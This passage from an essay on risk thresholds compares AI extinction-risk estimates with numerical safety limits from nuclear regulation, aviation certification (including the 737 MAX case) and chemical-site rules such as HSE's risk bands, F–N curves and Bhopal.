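4. The crew tries to restore power. If the steam pump has failed, they have about an hour, and half the time they do not manage it. If it is working, they have until its batteries run down, perhaps eight hours, and they fail only 1 time in 20.

| Diesel generators | Steam pump | Power back in time? | Frequency per year | Result |
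|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Not needed | 0.0499 | Core safe |
| Both fail | Works | Yes | 0.00009025 | Core safe |
| Both fail | Works | No | 0.00000475 | Core damage |
| Both fail | Fails | Yes | 0.0000025 | Core safe |
| Both fail | Fails | No | 0.0000025 | Core damage |

The two core damage rows add up to 0.00000725 a year, or about 1 in 138,000. Adding the results for all other initiating events, such as burst pipes, fires, floods and earthquakes, gives the plant's core damage frequency. This one tree would account for about 7% of the 1 in 10,000 benchmark. The NRC's advisory committee has supported the principle that a single issue should account for no more than about 10% of any objective.

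The result depends heavily on the judgement in step 2. If the diesel failures were independent, the result would be a fifth as large, about 1 in 690,000. If both diesels failed together 1 time in 250, the result would double, which would break the advisory committee's 10% guideline. Engineers can count how often a single diesel fails to start, but they have far fewer cases in which one cause disabled two.

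Analysts need further calculations to get from the frequency of core damage to the risk of death. Suppose the containment, the thick building around the reactor, fails in 1 out of 10 core damage accidents. The power-cut sequences would then release radioactivity about once in 1.4 million years. To calculate the risk to an individual, analysts also estimate the size of the release, the wind and weather, where people live and how quickly they can leave.

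ONR wants these estimates to be realistic where possible and accepts cautious assumptions where they cannot be. The NRC likewise compares mean estimates, not worst cases, with its objectives. A core damage frequency is therefore more like a forecaster's best guess than the cautious estimates of older safety engineering were, although other people can check the calculation behind it.

### How far to trust the calculation

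The Reactor Safety Study, directed by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen and published by the NRC in October 1975, was the first full calculation of this kind. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,000. In 1978, a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. The group was sure, however, that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because it had little data and dealt poorly with failures that share a cause. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

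Two months later the core at Three Mile Island partly melted. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water supply. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, so the accident improved the method's reputation. Engineers can use event trees to find a plant's weaknesses even if the estimate of total risk is badly wrong.

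Later calculations have the same difficulty with totals. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American campaign group critical of the industry, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Watts Bar was originally calculated to be 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, but after some recalculation only twice as likely. The group also cites a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors that has proved much less reliable in use than estimated in the risk assessments. It has an interest in choosing bad cases, but a sixfold change in the ratio between the two Tennessee plants is hard to explain by anything except the assumptions.

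Risk calculations hardly account for sabotage or how well a plant is run. The NRC's commissioners agreed in 1990 that the quality of a plant's operation is vital to its safety and that nobody can quantify it in the same way as other contributors to risk. In 1980 the advisory committee considered it difficult to show with high confidence that the frequency of a large fuel melt was much below 1 in 10,000, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. Designers have improved reactors since then, and the NRC says that risk estimates for new designs are at least ten times lower than for operating ones. The committee's doubt still applies to any claim that somebody has *demonstrated* a figure like 1 in 10 million.

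### The accident record

Five reactors at commercial power plants have suffered a major core melt: Three Mile Island unit 2 in 1979, Chernobyl unit 4 in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi units 1, 2 and 3 in 2011. The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the rate is roughly 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year, two and a half times the NRC benchmark.

Whether this contradicts the benchmark depends on how one counts Fukushima. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, we should expect two core melts in 20,000 reactor-years. If each reactor's accident were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 5%, so five melts would be fairly strong evidence that the true rate has been higher. But one earthquake and tsunami caused all the Fukushima melts. Counting them as one accident brings the total to three, or 1 in about 6,700 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more when two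 are expected is 32%. With only three accidents, the record is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 (a 95% interval).

The estimate may be too low because it leaves out three partial meltdowns, one at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Including them raises the count to six accidents, or 1 in about 3,300. The estimate may also be too high, because the record pools many designs, including the Chernobyl type, which no Western regulator had licensed, and because operators changed their plants after each major accident.

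Fukushima is also a real example of the problem in step 2 of the event tree. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami then flooded the emergency power equipment.

Experience can at least roughly test a figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The present world fleet would need about 23,000 years to accumulate ten million reactor-years, so a figure of 1 in 10 million has to rest almost entirely on the model.

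Core damage is also a poor guide to the number of deaths. Nobody died immediately at Three Mile Island, and later studies have found little or no effect on health. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, and a United Nations-backed assessment in 2005 projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed, though other estimates are much higher. At Fukushima, radiation killed nobody in the short term, but the evacuation contributed to the deaths of many elderly people.

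### The whole fleet and the comparison with AI

The regulators' figures each apply to one reactor, one site or one person, while Hubinger's estimate covers the whole world. For a worldwide comparison, suppose that each of the world's roughly 440 reactors had a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 per year and that accidents at different reactors were independent. The chance of no core damage anywhere in a given year would be 0.9999^440, or about 95.7%. The chance of at least one core damage accident would therefore be about 4.3% each year and about 36% over a decade.

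The worldwide figure of 4.3% a year is about four times the annual equivalent of Hubinger's 10%. For the 95 or so reactors in the United States, the NRC's own benchmark implies a 0.9% yearly chance of core damage somewhere in the country, almost the same as his figure, although many plants have lower estimates. It is therefore wrong to say that nuclear regulators would never accept a 1% yearly chance of an accident. No regulator chose the 4.3% for the world, and it would rise if countries built more reactors to the same standard.

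But a core damage accident may kill nobody, while Hubinger was talking about everyone dying, so ONR's figures for accidents that kill 100 or more people are a closer comparison. If all 440 reactors stood on separate sites, each at the basic safety level of 1 in 100,000, the chance of such an accident somewhere would be about 0.44% a year. It would be lower in practice because many sites have several reactors. Hubinger's figure is more than twice 0.44%, for an event that would kill about 80 million times as many people as ONR's minimum of 100.

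One could try to allow for the difference in harm by lowering the tolerated frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. ONR's level of 1 in 100,000 a year for 100 deaths at one site would then become 1 in 8 trillion for 8 billion deaths. I would not take that number seriously as a limit, because ONR did not design its level for extrapolation over eight orders of magnitude and nobody could demonstrate compliance with the result. But a fair adjustment for harm does widen the gap with AI by a very large factor.

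Comparing the risk to an individual avoids the extrapolation, because one person's death is the same harm whether a nuclear accident or AI causes it. ONR's basic safety level for an individual is 1 in 10,000, the same as HSE's limit, so Hubinger's figure is again about a hundred times higher. It is 21,000 times the American figure for prompt death near a plant. This comparison leaves out the loss of all future generations, which makes extinction worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

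Whether an optimistic estimate meets ONR's standards also depends on the measure. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is below ONR's level for risk to an individual but about five times its level for an accident that kills 100 people.

British practice also casts doubt on converting a ten-year AI estimate to a constant yearly rate. Nuclear plants sometimes go through periods of higher risk, for instance when workers break into an old containment to dismantle it. In its draft, ONR tells inspectors that an operator should not justify such a period solely by numerical estimates or by averaging the risk over a longer time. If most of the danger from AI falls within a year or two, ONR would not accept an average like 1.05% as sufficient justification. Where the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain, its inspectors may choose to focus on the hazard itself.

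## Passenger aircraft

The smallest number in the debate about AI risk is an aviation safety limit. An airliner's manufacturer must show that any failure likely to bring the aircraft down is "extremely improbable", which regulators usually take to mean about one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit applies separately to each kind of failure on one type of aircraft. The chance of a crash from all causes is much higher, though still far below a 10% chance of catastrophe.

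### One in a billion per flight-hour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, asks manufacturers to list the ways in which an aircraft's systems could fail and to classify each "failure condition" by its worst effects. The worse the effects, the rarer the condition has to be. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight-hour |
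|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The American regulation uses the words "extremely improbable" but gives no number. The figure of one in a billion comes from guidance, which the FAA says does not have the force of law, and a calculated result up to three times too high can still count as "on the order of" that figure. The rule is stricter than the number in other respects. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part, and a manufacturer cannot rely on a calculation that meets the number if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

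The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials reached it in three steps:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours.
2. They attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's own systems, as opposed to causes such as pilot error. That gave a target of one per 10 million flight-hours for all system failures together.
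3. Nobody could check a design against that total without analysing every system on the aircraft at once. The officials therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: one in 10 million divided by 100, or one in a billion.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the same derivation and says in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* that the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily".

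Suppose that 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in all. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of ever occurring on any of them. With 100 such conditions, we should expect seven or eight accidents. The FAA accordingly warns that its values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so designers reach the figure by multiplying failure probabilities, as nuclear engineers do. If three computers each fail once in 1,000 hours and share no common cause of failure, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

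The FAA applies its numerical limits only to what it calls "statistically controllable" hazards. These exclude software errors, because code does not wear out at a measurable rate. For complex systems, regulators also rely on "development assurance", which means planned checks on the requirements, the design and the finished product. The FAA exempts evacuation equipment from the rule because emergencies vary too much for anyone to calculate the probability of a failed evacuation. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

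An AI system that pursues the wrong goals is more like a design error than a worn-out part, so an aviation regulator would probably not begin by asking for a calculation showing a one-in-a-billion risk. But it would not approve the system merely because that calculation was impossible.

### How often airliners crash

The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents among 38.7 million commercial flights in 2025, or one per 4.8 million. A single crash can noticeably change the yearly figure, so the 2021–2025 average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights is a better guide. A decade earlier, the average was one per 3.5 million.

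Because a fatal accident does not always kill everyone on board, IATA also calculates a "fatality risk", which weights each accident by the share of people on board who died. For 2021–2025 it was 0.12 per million flights, so a passenger on a random flight had about a 1 in 8 million chance of being killed. In 2025 the risk was zero for European airlines and 2.19 per million flights for African ones.

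These rates are per flight, while the certification limit is per flight-hour. If the average flight lasts two hours, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights is about one per 11 million flight-hours. The observed rate from all causes is then about 90 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition and about a tenth of the rate the British officials started from.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

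The certification limits protect passengers only if manufacturers classify each hazard correctly. Boeing misclassified a hazard on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle, so Boeing added software called MCAS that adjusted the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS could act on the reading of a single sensor.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigator (NTSB), Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. It had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but without simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that a faulty sensor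 would also set off.

The current limits allow a major failure condition to occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures does not cover major conditions. In its later review of the aircraft, FAA (2021) lists reliance on one sensor as the first safety issue.

Boeing had evidence that its assumption was wrong. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA. It also had a commercial reason to keep the new aircraft as similar as possible to the old one. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the two. Koessler and colleagues list the incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the arguments against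 risk thresholds for AI, and this case suggests their concern is justified.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. One of its sensors read about 20 degrees too high, and the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, switched off the automatic tail adjustment and landed safely.

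The FAA then estimated what would happen if nobody fixed the software. The record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing dates this risk assessment to 3 December 2018. International Business Times reports that the assessment projected 15 fatal crashes over a 45-year lifespan, an average of one every three years.

The FAA did not ground the aircraft. It had told airlines to follow existing procedures if the nose pitched down without a command (briefing paper for the U.S. House of Representatives, 2019), but its directive did not mention MCAS (Aerospace America, 2019). Boeing was working on a software update. In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told two senior congressmen that the crash was a "one off" and blamed poor performance by the pilots.

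A calculation with invented but plausible inputs helps show why waiting could have looked tolerable. Suppose the 15 crashes referred to a future fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year. The projection would then mean one crash per 45 million flight-hours, about 22 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. But fewer than 400 aircraft were in service at the time, and a fleet of 400 would have had about a 2.6% chance of another crash each year, before allowing for the warning to pilots.

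The second crash came on 10 March 2019, 97 days after the date of the assessment, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX went down shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later. On the same inputs, the chance of a crash within 97 days was about 0.7%. It is much more likely that the estimate was too low than that the FAA was extraordinarily unlucky.

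Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the second crash, argued in his Senate testimony that there was no excuse for inaction after the first (Stumo, 2020, *Statement of Michael Stumo*). Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that the FAA had "rolled the dice" despite its own calculations. In a reply to the committee's report, quoted by CBS News, the FAA said it was already acting on what it had learned from internal and independent reviews.

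The FAA therefore knowingly tolerated a risk above its design limits for three months. Its estimate may have implied a yearly chance of a crash above 1.05%, the annual equivalent of Hubinger's 10%. But the case is a poor precedent for accepting a risk from AI, because the harm at stake was the loss of one aircraft and the people on it, the FAA expected a fix, and Congress treated the decision as a scandal.

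### "Would you board this plane?"

The best-known comparison between AI and flying comes from a March 2023 New York Times essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone on board. They wrote that technology companies were racing to put all of humanity on that plane.

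The 10% came from the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey. The organisers wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17%, replied. Questions varied among respondents, and 162 of them estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 10%.

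Another group answered a broader question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances in general, and their median was 5%. The broader event includes the narrower one, so its median should have been at least as high as the 10% for the narrower question. Either the wording influenced the answers or the two groups happened to differ, and in both cases the 10% was less reliable than it looked.

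The essay, and others who repeated the claim, made several mistakes:

- The essay attributed the result to more than 700 people. That was roughly the total for the whole survey, and half of the 162 who answered the question is 81.
- It described them as top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies. They were authors of conference papers, and many of them had no part in building the systems that the essay was about.
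- Everyone on the imaginary plane dies, whereas the survey question also covered disempowerment. The essay mentioned this in brackets, but many later versions of the claim spoke only of extinction.
- Some versions turned half of the respondents into half of all AI researchers, although five in six of the people invited had not replied.

Later evidence supports the claim better than the 2022 data did. In the larger survey of December 2024, about half of the respondents gave at least 10%. Hubinger, who does work on the systems in question, has since also given at least 10% for extinction alone.

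The mistakes also matter less because the gap is so wide. A 10% chance of a crash is 560,000 times the actual rate of fatal accidents per flight. At 10% per flight, 2025 would have had about 3.9 million fatal crashes, or more than 10,000 a day, instead of eight in the whole year. If the engineers had said 1%, the flight would still be 56,000 times as dangerous as a normal one, and hardly anyone would board. If only one engineer in a hundred said 10% and the others said zero, a passenger who gave them all equal weight would put the risk at 0.1%, or 5,600 times the normal rate.

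In September 2026, Axios offered a more careful version of the analogy, in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing still does not know how to make it safe. The warning comes from a single senior insider, as Hubinger's did, and concerns a future product, so it does not imply that the plane the passengers are on is dangerous. The obvious response is to ask why Boeing is still building the new aircraft.

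### How well the comparison holds up

A passenger who hears the warning can refuse to board, but people can't opt out of the risks of AI in the same way, so readers asked "would you board?" don't really have that choice. Company executives and governments do, but they also have to consider the consequences of not developing AI. A passenger who refuses to fly misses a trip, while a government that stops AI development may lose new medicines, or may find that another country has developed AI and exposed everyone to the risk anyway.

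Defenders of the analogy can reply that the lack of a choice makes things worse. People accept much larger risks when they choose them, as climbers do, but with AI a few companies would be choosing for everybody. I think this is right, and it supports the demand that somebody accountable to the public should make the decision. It doesn't settle what they should decide, because the benefits of AI and the behaviour of rivals still matter.

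The analogy also treats a risk spread over years as the risk of a single flight. Someone who took ten flights with a 10% risk of death on each would have a 65% chance of dying, whereas Hubinger's 10% covers the whole decade. A fairer comparison is with the number of ordinary flights that carry the same total risk of death. At IATA's average risk of 0.12 per million flights, Hubinger's figure equals about 880,000 flights, or 240 a day for ten years. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 equals a little over one flight a day for 78 years. That daily rate may be close to a busy short-haul pilot's, but it lasts much longer than a career. The argument therefore depends heavily on whose estimate the reader believes, more than the boarding question suggests.

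Anyone can check aviation's accident rate, unlike a credence about AI. Airlines complete tens of millions of flights a year, and a 10% accident rate would be obvious within hours. Repeated flights also let aviation correct its mistakes, which may not be possible with AI. IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, of which 43 killed nobody, and investigators can learn from each of them. Regulators misjudged the danger of the 737 MAX but grounded it after two crashes. If the first AI failure kills everyone, nobody will be left to investigate it or fix the design. A defender can fairly conclude that such a risk calls for more caution before first use than aviation needs.

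Finally, the plane in the 2023 essay is finished and at the gate, while the superintelligence that worries Hubinger does not exist. A 10% estimate for an aircraft still being designed would be less shocking, because engineers would expect to find and remove the faults, and the estimate should fall before anyone bought a ticket. An AI researcher's 10% may not fall in this way. If it is a forecast of what will actually happen, it already allows for the repairs the researcher expects developers to make.

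The defenders' better answer is that Boeing may design whatever it likes, but an airliner cannot carry paying passengers until its manufacturer has shown the regulator that it meets the rules. A manufacturer that admitted it had no plan for making the aircraft safe could not do this. On this point the Axios version is stronger than the original, because Hubinger made much the same admission about superintelligence. However, an aircraft under test endangers mainly its crew and the people beneath it. If an AI system could escape human control during development, a certificate required only for its public release would come too late to prevent that.

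## Chemical sites

People who live beside a chemical works have not chosen its risks, and one accident can kill hundreds of them. Britain and the Netherlands have published figures for the risk to an individual neighbour and for the chance of a mass-casualty accident. The United States regulates such plants without a general numerical limit.

### The three bands

HSE sorts risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable whatever the benefits, so the activity has to change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A risk in the bottom band is broadly acceptable. People treat risks of that size as trivial in daily life, and inspectors don't usually ask for further measures to reduce them. The middle band is called tolerable. A company may carry on with a risk in this band if it has assessed the risk properly, has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable and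 checks from time to time that this is still so.

The table below lists the boundaries for the risk of death. Its last column comes from TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook.

| Yearly risk of death to one person | What the boundary means | Life expectancy lost under constant exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this for workers | About 3 years |
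| 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this for the public | 117 days |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable below this for both | About 1 day |

HSE compares these figures with a background risk of death from all causes of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. A hazard at the public limit raises that risk by about 1%, while Hubinger's 1.05% a year would roughly double it.

The two upper limits rarely affect decisions. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry, 1 in 15,000 in mining and 1 in 21,000 in construction, all well below the limit for workers. HSE says it derived the limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and it calls them guidelines to be used with common sense. Industry still uses them widely, and *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, argues that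 industry often gets them wrong.

A low risk can also warrant enforcement. In the late 1990s, the public's yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, inside the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and leaving their tenants exposed to the danger.

### "Reasonably practicable"

Most regulation applies to risks in the tolerable band. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and operators of major chemical sites must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. In guidance for chemical sites that it has since withdrawn, HSE treated these as the same duty. An operator must first follow established good practice, whatever the calculated risk. It must then explain what more it could do and why it has not done it. Cost justifies leaving out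 a measure only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose an explosion at a fuel depot would kill 50 people and has an estimated frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. A new shut-off system would halve the frequency.

1. The system would prevent an average of 0.0025 deaths a year (50 × 1/20,000), or 0.075 deaths over 30 years.
2. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is about £124,000.
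3. The guidance mentions a factor of up to 10 for risks close to the limit. With that factor, the operator would have to install the system unless it cost more than about £1.24 million.

Avoided clean-up costs and damage to the depot would raise the figure.

By the same calculation, halving the annual equivalent of Hubinger's estimate for one year would prevent 42 million deaths on average, worth £69 trillion before any extra factor. But HSE's valuation is meant for small changes in small risks, and HSE doesn't consider cost-benefit analysis applicable above the unacceptable line. Still, a company that was under this duty and accepted Hubinger's estimate would find it hard to argue that any effective precaution was too expensive.

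HSE considers a ban when it can find no control it trusts. Such bans are rare, but one covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very difficult to contain. HSE also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely. When it knows too little for an ordinary risk assessment, it constructs credible scenarios and regulates on the assumption that they could happen. For example, it may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer. Under that practice, the lack of a reliable probability of catastrophe would be a reason to control AI more tightly.

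HSE is also stricter about new exposures. Its figure for new housing near chemical sites, 1 in 100,000 a year, is a tenth of the general limit for the public, because refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with altering existing ones. Superintelligence does not exist yet either, but people disagree about whether much would be lost by not building it.

### Limits on large accidents

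Engineers show the risk of mass-casualty accidents on an F–N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. On axes where each step multiplies the value by ten, a regulator can draw a limit as a straight line. When N rises tenfold, the highest frequency allowed falls to a tenth if the line's slope is −1, or to a hundredth if it is −2.

HSE has published only one limit for accidents that kill many people. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if the estimated frequency for one site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from an examination of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and it rests on a political judgement about that one place. Parliament discussed the risk to people living nearby, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after improvements.

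HSE's guidance for chemical sites extends this point to other death tolls with a slope of −1, which matches the record of past accidents. But HSE did not force companies to reduce societal risk if no individual's risk was too high. It asked them to make affordable improvements voluntarily and expected larger gains when they replaced old plant. In the 2000s, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion.

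Dutch rules for individuals are stricter and legally binding. A decree in Staatsblad (2004), the Dutch official gazette, set a limit of 1 in a million a year for homes and other vulnerable buildings near hazardous sites. The calculation assumes that a person is at the spot day and night, outdoors and unprotected, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local officials from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is about 50 times the Dutch limit.

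For large accidents, the decree gave three values per site: 1 in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. These values fit the line F = 0.001/N², where F is the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths. Local authorities had to compare a site with the line and justify their decision even if the site was below it, but the values were never a hard limit.

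A slope of −2 expresses an aversion to large accidents, like the extra weight that the NRC's advisers proposed for them in 1980. TU Delft also shows how to derive the 0.001 by sharing a national allowance among many sites. Write C for the constant in F = C/N². The formula is:

C = (100β / (k√n))²

Here β reflects how voluntary and beneficial the activity is, k is the strength of the aversion, and n is the number of independent sites. With β = 0.03, k = 3 and n = 1,000, C is 0.001.

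The Netherlands has since stopped requiring the curve. An evaluation concluded that it meant little to officials and residents. The Environment Act, in force since 2024, relies on maps of where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explains that authorities must still consider the chance of an accident that kills ten or more people. They may still ask for a calculation.

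### Extending the lines to eight billion deaths

Both lines can be extended to the death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people. The British line, F = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N, then gives 1.25 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in a trillion a year. The Dutch line gives 0.001 divided by 8 billion squared, or about 1.6 × 10⁻²³.

| Deaths, at least | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
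| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

The only official figures in the table are the British one for 50 deaths and the Dutch ones for 10, 100 and 1,000.

Hubinger's estimate of 1.05% a year is about 8 billion times the limit the British line gives for extinction, and roughly equal to the limit it gives for an accident that kills one person. The superforecasters' median is about 40 million times the extinction limit.

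No regulator drew either line for this purpose. HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crowd crush in a stadium. The Dutch values stop at 1,000 deaths, so applying them to 8 billion means extending the line to a death toll 8 million times larger. Both lines are also meant for one site among many, but there is only one human population. Setting n to 1 in the Dutch formula loosens the limit by a factor of 1,000, to about 10⁻²⁰, which makes no practical difference.

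As with the figure extrapolated from ONR's level, nobody could show that an activity met such a limit. A rate of 1 in 800 billion a year means one extinction, on average, in nearly 60 times the present age of the universe. The chance of an error in calculating such a rate would matter more than the rate itself. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and the yearly risk in that case is 1 in a million, the total yearly risk is already 1 in a billion.

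The exercise can't produce a usable limit for AI. The two results differ by a factor of 80 billion, nearly all of it because of the slope, which is a judgement about how much worse one big disaster is than many small ones. HSE moved away from giving large accidents extra weight and came to prefer the plain expected number of deaths. The case for extra weight is stronger for extinction than for a chemical explosion, because nobody would be left to recover, but that doesn't justify −2 or any other particular slope.

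Hubinger's estimate would exceed the limit even without the extrapolation, if 8 billion deaths were treated as no worse than 50. The limit would then stay at 1 in 5,000 a year, and the estimate would be about 50 times too high. The superforecasters' estimate would pass, but only under that assumption.

### A refinery's risk matrix

Companies also set their own limits. A former ExxonMobil engineer describes how this works in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in December 2025. MIRI is a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, though the engineer writes in a personal capacity.

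A refinery plots its hazards on a grid called a risk matrix. One axis shows the yearly likelihood, rounded to the nearest power of ten, and the other shows the consequence, such as first aid, a hospital stay, long-term disability or death. In the engineer's invented examples, a valve might have a 1 in 10 chance of scalding a worker each year, and an old tower a 1 in 100 chance of collapsing and killing bystanders. The response depends on the colour of the square. Managers may tolerate an orange risk for a time, monitoring it closely while they schedule and carry out repairs. If they cannot reduce a red risk even temporarily, they might shut the whole plant.

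A well-run American refinery routinely accepts, at most, very roughly a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of one death from a single source. The engineer notes that this is close to an average American's risk of dying in a car crash. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of the tower collapsing would be a hundred times its ceiling.

The ceiling applies to each hazard separately, so a site's total risk can exceed it. A refinery with 50 independent hazards at the ceiling would have about a 0.5% chance each year that at least one of them killed somebody. The engineer admits to ignoring this combined risk, and TU Delft points out that risk matrices generally leave out the combined effect of several possible accidents, which an F–N curve includes. For hazards that could kill tens or thousands of people, assessors use a larger matrix, carry out much longer studies and require several layers of protection.

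The engineer then places AI on the matrix, using the 5–10% median from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and concludes that a mature industry facing such a risk would halt operations immediately. The engineer also cautions against taking the comparison literally, because the survey figure covers a whole field, not one project in one year, and leaves out the benefits of AI.

These corrections change the likelihood but not the harm. Spread over a century, a 5% risk is about 1 in 1,950 a year, five times the refinery's ceiling. Divided equally among ten AI projects, that annual risk would be about half the ceiling for each. But the ceiling is for the death of one operator, and no refinery accepts the same likelihood of killing a city.

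Based on the engineer's guesses, a halt would not bring the risk down to refinery levels either. An international ban on superintelligence might cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and heavy investment in alignment research might cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, both measures together would leave a total risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000.

In a footnote, the engineer concedes that companies try everything to avoid a shutdown, often including motivated reasoning. The claim that any mature industry would stop therefore describes good practice, which companies do not always follow.

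### Bhopal

At Bhopal in India, the company kept its pesticide plant running. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, and set off a runaway reaction. The gas spread over the crowded districts next to the plant. TU Delft gives an estimate of 3,000 people killed and more than 200,000 severely injured, and other estimates of the deaths are much higher. How the water got in is disputed. Union Carbide, the plant's American parent company, has blamed sabotage.

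The plant's defences against such a release included a refrigeration system to keep the liquid too cold to react quickly, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. By that night the refrigeration had been off for months, the flare was disconnected for repairs, and the scrubber was on standby and could not have coped with the flow. Union Carbide engineers had warned in 1982 that toxic material could escape from the production unit or its storage tanks.

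Suppose, for illustration, that a runaway reaction starts once in 100 years and that each of the three defences fails 1 time in 20, independently of the others. A large release would then happen about once in 800,000 years. With all three defences out of action, it would happen once in 100 years, or 8,000 times as often, but the assessment on file would still show the old figure.

The engineer in MIRI's article calls a failure hidden if it does not show in normal operation, like a flat spare tyre. Bhopal's staff knew that some of the equipment was off, but the plant could still make pesticide without its flare. The failures also shared a cause, since the same managers were responsible for all three systems. A calculated risk therefore applies to the real plant only while someone keeps its safeguards working.

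### Regulation without a number

Bhopal led the US Congress to add accident prevention to the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the Risk Management Program to carry it out. The program requires owners of sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to prevent accidental releases and limit their effects, as DLA Piper's *EPA proposes revisions to the prescriptive Risk Management Program* (2026) explains.

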